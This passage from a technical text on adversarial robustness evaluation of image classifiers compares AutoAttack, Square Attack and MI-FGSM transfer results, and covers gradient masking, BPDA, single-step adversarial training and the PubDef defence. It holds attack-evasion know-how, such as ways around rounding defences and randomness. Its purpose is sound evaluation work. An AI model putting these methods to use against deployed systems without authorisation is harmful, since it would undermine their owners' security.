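In *RobustBlack*, revised in February 2026, Djilani's team ran untargeted black-box attacks on nine classifiers from this ranking, using 5,000 ImageNet images and ε = 4/255. For MI-FGSM, they took ten steps of 2/255 with μ = 1 on a normally trained WideResNet-50-2. They allowed Square Attack 1,000 queries per image. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded, counting any changed prediction as a success. A dash means the published tables have no figure.

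| Rank | Target | Robust accuracy, % | AutoAttack, % | Square Attack, % | MI-FGSM, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | 59.56 | 25.98 | 8.65 | 0.56 |
| 2 | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L, mixed | 58.50 | 25.48 | – | 2.03 |
| 3 | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48 | 25.95 | 8.56 | 0.49 |
| 5 | Swin-B | 56.16 | 27.14 | 8.71 | 0.37 |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-B | 55.82 | 28.01 | 8.90 | 0.63 |
| 12 | ViT-S with convolutional first layers | 48.08 | 34.76 | – | 0.89 |
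| 17 | WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14 | 42.87 | 15.09 | 1.34 |
| 18 | ResNet-50 | 34.96 | 43.84 | 16.05 | 1.68 |
| 21 | ResNet-18 | 25.32 | 50.53 | 20.58 | 1.28 |

The bottom three models had plain adversarial training. The Swin and ConvNeXt models, apart from the mixed one, also had heavy data augmentation, extensive pretraining and weight averaging.

On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeded 26 times as often as MI-FGSM. A developer who ran only MI-FGSM could easily conclude that adversarial training had solved the problem, especially since MI-FGSM succeeded on 57.77% of images against a normally trained ResNet-50. Raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 increased MI-FGSM's success rate on the adversarially trained network to only about 11%, or about 13% with five times as many steps.

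Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack is a reasonable guide to robustness against black-box attacks. The Square Attack column supports this, where the success rate falls from about 20% on the weakest network to under 9% on the strongest. MI-FGSM's success rates are too low to rank the plain adversarially trained networks. The attack succeeded more often against ResNet-50 than against ResNet-18, which is the less robust of the two under AutoAttack, but the difference is about the size of the sampling error.

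### The mixed ensemble

The second-place classifier has the lowest AutoAttack success rate in the table and the highest MI-FGSM success rate. BASES, an attack that queries the target to adjust how much weight it gives each of ten substitutes, also succeeded more often on this classifier than on Swin-L (4.77% against 1.26%). The classifier combines the outputs of a robust network and a normally trained one. Djilani's team suggest that images crafted on normal substitutes fool the normally trained half.

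They report that the pattern persists at larger budgets, but their tables only partly support this. At 4/255, the mixed classifier looked worse than both Swin-L and ResNet-18. At 16/255, MI-FGSM succeeded on 6.23% of images against the mixed classifier, still well above the 3.43% for Swin-L but only half the 12.40% for ResNet-18.

### Matching the substitute to the target

Much of MI-FGSM's weakness in these tests comes from the substitute. Djilani's team repeated the attack with two WideResNet-101-2 substitutes, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The table gives the success rates in percent. As described earlier, a robust substitute raises the success rate against robust targets but lowers it against normal ones.

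| Target | Standard substitute | Robust substitute |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normally trained | 51.62 | 15.96 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 12.44 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.60 | 9.67 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L, mixed | 2.00 | 7.59 |
| Swin-L | 0.51 | 8.94 |

The mixed classifier did worst against attacks made with the standard substitute and best against those made with the robust substitute. We would expect this if its normally trained half makes it vulnerable to ordinary transfer attacks.

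The LGV attack gained little from the robust substitute. It keeps training the substitute at a high learning rate and saves copies along the way. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of these copies, and none had any robust accuracy left. Ten copies made by another attack, GHOST, kept 51.54% on average. An evaluator who modifies a robust substitute should therefore measure its robustness again before using it to craft adversarial images.

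An evaluator should try both kinds of substitute model, since a real attacker can. Even then, the measured accuracy is only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. With the robust substitute, MI-FGSM succeeded about a quarter as often as AutoAttack on ResNet-18 and about a third as often on Swin-L.

### Figures that disagree

Several numbers in *RobustBlack* differ between its text and tables or between tables. MI-FGSM's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 is 1.68% in one table and 1.53% in another, a negligible difference. LGV's is given as both 2.92% and 1.33%, a twofold difference, though both are far below AutoAttack's. The average gain from robust substitutes against robust targets is 6.49 points in the introduction, 6.42 in the results, and 6.46 when averaged over the 44 attack-target pairs in the tables. The number of defences is eight in the abstract but nine in the experiments.

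Two of the headline comparisons need more care. The introduction says LGV's success rate falls from 87.39% to 2.17% under adversarial training, but the higher figure is for a ResNet-50 and the lower one for a ResNet-18. Square Attack's 79% success rate is reported once for the undefended network and once as a result of raising the budget to 16/255. It is safer not to cite that number until someone has checked it against the released code.

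None of this affects the main result, which is that AutoAttack succeeds at least 12 times as often as MI-FGSM on each of the nine networks.

### When the white-box test fails

AutoAttack found far more errors than the transfer attack did, as expected. An attacker with the target's parameters can do everything a transfer attacker can, including crafting images on a substitute, so the best white-box attack must succeed at least as often. If transferred images lower accuracy more than a white-box attack does at the same perturbation budget, the white-box test has failed to find errors that exist.

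A common cause is gradient masking. Suppose the developer of the cat-and-dog classifier adds a step that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10. The original image, with pixels 100, 120, 90 and 110, stays the same and still scores 9. Rounding removes any tiny change to a pixel, so every gradient is zero. FGSM and I-FGSM then leave the image unchanged, however many steps I-FGSM takes, and the classifier looks invulnerable. But the image crafted earlier on the substitute, with pixels 92, 128, 82 and 118, rounds to 90, 130, 80 and 120 and scores −5, so the target classifies it as a dog.

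The transferred image works because making it didn't require the target's gradient. A white-box attacker can also get past the rounding by using BPDA, a method Carlini and colleagues recommend. BPDA runs a step such as rounding normally when computing the output, but computes the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged. In the example, this recovers the original four weights.

The evaluator should compare the attacks image by image, because average accuracy can hide failures of the white-box attack. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images is 60% under a white-box attack and 65% under a transfer attack. If the classifier gets 50 images right under the white-box attack but wrong under the transfer attack, robust accuracy is at most 55%, and the evaluator should find out why the white-box attack missed those 50. The cause might be gradient masking, but it could also be a bug, a poor step size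 or too few steps.

Gradient masking is still possible when a white-box attack does better than a transfer attack. The masking can weaken the white-box attack while a badly chosen substitute model weakens the transfer attack even more.

### Single-step adversarial training

Single-step adversarial training caused the best-known case of gradient masking. This method makes FGSM images on the current network at each training step and trains on them. It was attractive because it needs only one extra gradient per image. The networks seemed robust to white-box FGSM but remained vulnerable to FGSM images transferred from other networks and to white-box attacks with several steps. One example is the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, whose accuracy was 96.9% under FGSM but 0.8% under seven small steps.

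Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, looked at when this happens during training. They tracked the ratio

R = (loss on FGSM images) / (loss on the same images when clean)

An attack that works makes R greater than 1. When a small network was trained on MNIST with FGSM images, R rose at first, then dropped rapidly, and fell below 1 after about 2,000 training steps. From then on, the FGSM images were easier for the network than the clean ones, so they were no longer adversarial in practice.

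Throughout training, they also tested the network on a set of FGSM images crafted on a separate, normally trained network with ε = 0.3, which was effectively a transfer test. The loss on this set began to rise just as R began to fall, so the network was getting worse at handling transferred images while FGSM images crafted on the network itself stopped working against it. When they trained with multi-step images instead, R rose and then levelled off, and the loss on the transferred set did not rise.

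Vivek and Babu attribute the failure to overfitting early in training. In support, they found that randomly switching off units (dropout) after every nonlinear layer let single-step training produce networks that also resisted a 40-step PGD attack. Dropout only near the output, which is more usual, helped much less. A developer using single-step training can repeat their test with little computation by crafting one fixed set of images on another network and checking the loss on those images during training.

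### Other checks on a white-box attack

Carlini and colleagues propose many checks, including comparing transfer accuracy with white-box accuracy. Most of the others compare white-box attacks with one another, so an evaluator should consider whether they apply to transfer results before using them.

| Check | Result expected from white-box attacks | Whether to expect the same from transfer |
|---|---|---|
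| Compare several steps with one | Several steps succeed more often | No. I-FGSM often transfers worse than FGSM |
| Raise ε | Success rises | Usually |
| Double the number of steps | Success stays about the same | Not always. MI-FGSM can get worse with 50 steps |
| Remove the limit on ε | Success reaches 100% | Not necessarily, because the attack follows the substitute |
| Compare with an attack that uses queries but no gradients | The gradient attack succeeds more often | No. The query attack has access to the target |

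The last row shows that AutoAttack did better than both Square Attack and MI-FGSM on the robust ResNet-50, so the gradients were useful to an attacker who had them. Square Attack's lead over MI-FGSM is therefore not a sign of gradient masking.

White-box attacks also need enough steps. Carlini and colleagues say that with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of one grey level, they generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although researchers have needed a million in some cases. Trying ten random starting points per image can also help. Running both I-FGSM and PGD adds little because they are nearly the same attack. Adding an attack that works differently, such as one that uses only the model's predicted labels, is more useful.

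Defences that include randomness are harder to test because the target's gradient changes on each pass, and query-based attacks work less well because the same image produces different outputs. The evaluator should first fix the randomness and confirm that the attack works, then average the gradient over many random draws at every step.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not. They care most about adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs after studying a defence in order to break it. Existing attacks and their default settings suit existing defences, so they may fail against a new one because of problems that a determined attacker could quickly fix.

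Transfer tests with MI-FGSM's default settings are not adaptive. An evaluator can adapt them by putting the defence's preprocessing in front of the substitute, or by giving the substitute the same kind of training as the target. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for assuming that the attacker doesn't know about the defence, even in a black-box test. A defender may keep something secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, but the secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries.

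### Defences aimed at transfer itself

A defence can also target transfer attacks alone. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue that white-box tests assume an unrealistically powerful attacker, and that defending against one lowers clean accuracy too much. They instead assume an attacker who downloads public models, uses them to craft adversarial images and sends these to the target, but who cannot train their own network or run an attack that needs many queries. They expect ordinary security measures, such as rate limits and hidden confidence scores, to stop other attacks.

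Their training method resembles adversarial training, except that the adversarial images come from other people's models. Before training starts, they run PGD on three or four public models, each trained by a different method: normally, adversarially under an L-infinity budget, adversarially under an L2 budget (for CIFAR-10 only), or for robustness to image corruption. They then train the new classifier on both clean images and these adversarial ones. Because the public models never change, the images can be reused in many training runs. They estimate that 50 passes through the data take about half as much computing time as with standard adversarial training, including the time to make the images.

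The reported accuracy is the lowest across all 264 combinations of 11 attacks and 24 public models.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under the worst transfer attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 |
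| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet | None | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

DVERGE and TRS are ensembles of networks trained to have different weaknesses, so that an image that fools one member may fail on the others. They did slightly worse than a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, TRS did better than the single network, 39.1% to 32.8%, while DVERGE barely learned the task. Sitawarin's team did not have the computing resources to train either on ImageNet. Training the members to differ from one another also does not ensure that they differ from the attacker's substitute model.

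PubDef's advantage on ImageNet may be smaller than the table suggests. The adversarially trained classifier in that comparison came from RobustBench and appears to be the same ResNet-50 that keeps 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. It kept 36.2% under the transfer attacks, which is surprisingly close to the AutoAttack result for ordinary transfer attacks. If the budgets were the same, the most likely explanation is that the 24 public models included this classifier or a close relative, which would make the test nearly white-box. The scores of exactly 0.0% for undefended classifiers also suggest a nearly white-box test. The attack is realistic because anyone can download a public classifier, but a company that adversarially trained a private one would probably keep more than 36.2%.

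The figures also describe one attack at a time. An attacker who tried several combinations on each image would do better, so at most 63.0% of images can survive all 264.

The argument for PubDef is that it stops the easiest attack with little loss of clean accuracy. Downloading a model and running public code takes little skill, while collecting data and training a good substitute takes much more. If a single failed attempt raises an alarm, as it might in a login system, the attacker may get no chance to learn from queries. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by about 17 points, compared with about 2 for PubDef, and few companies would accept the larger loss to guard against rare attacks.

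PubDef's protection depends on the attacker staying within its assumptions. A white-box PGD attack reduces its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduces it to 55.2% with 100 queries and 8.8% with 1,000. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each query, which keeps accuracy at 79.8% after 1,000 queries but lowers clean accuracy to 88.9%. However, randomness tends to defeat query attacks that are not adapted to it. An attacker who averaged the outputs of repeated queries might do better, and 1,000 queries is a modest limit.

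A new substitute model may be the larger threat. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private one and perhaps bypass the defence. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, leaving the L2-trained model out of PubDef's training lowered accuracy under the worst attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-robust model lowered it by 31.7 points. The defence generalises well to new attacks and to new models of familiar kinds, but apparently much less well to models trained in ways the defender did not anticipate.

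An attacker can also combine transfer with queries. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that use the target's outputs to fine-tune a substitute, to reweight an ensemble of substitutes, or to pick the substitute whose images transfer best. Other hybrid attacks start a query attack from a transferred image. Some of these attacks may be possible even under a strict query limit.

PubDef is still a sensible option for a developer who can keep the parameters secret and limit queries. The developer should claim only resistance to transfer attacks from public models, and should test that claim with at least one substitute whose training method played no part in the defence. Testing only with PGD or MI-FGSM on familiar models would repeat the mistake developers made with single-step adversarial training, when they tested networks with the same attack they had trained on.

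### Reading the four accuracies together

Evaluators who have the target's parameters should report white-box accuracy beside the clean, noise and transfer accuracies. The table shows common patterns using invented accuracies, in percent. The images and ε are the same throughout, the noise is at least as large as the attack's changes, and the white-box attack is multi-step unless noted otherwise.

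| Clean | Noise | Transfer | White-box | Likely meaning | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 78 | 30 | 0 | The target has no effective defence | Train a substitute on separate data to estimate what an outsider could do |
| 63 | 62 | 61 | 35 | The target had adversarial training, and the substitute did not | Craft images on a robust substitute and run AutoAttack |
| 80 | 78 | 75 | 0 | The target resists these substitutes but is not robust | Use a substitute with a different training method, then Square Attack with at least 1,000 queries |
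| 80 | 78 | 45 | 70 | The white-box attack has failed, through gradient masking or a bug | Look at the images that only transfer breaks, try an attack without gradients, and apply BPDA to any rounding or denoising step |
| 93 | 92 | 70 | 97 (FGSM only) | Single-step adversarial training has masked the gradients | Run a white-box attack with many small steps |
| 80 | 78 | 77 | 76 | Either the target is robust or both attacks are broken | Run the same code on an undefended network, raise ε until accuracy falls to guessing, then design an adaptive attack |
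| 80 | 45 | 40 | 0 | Changes of this size cause errors in almost any direction | Lower ε and compare the attack with shuffled perturbations |
| 45 | 44 | 42 | 38 | The attacks do little, but the defence may have cost too much clean accuracy | Test the undefended version on the same images and estimate how common attacks will be |
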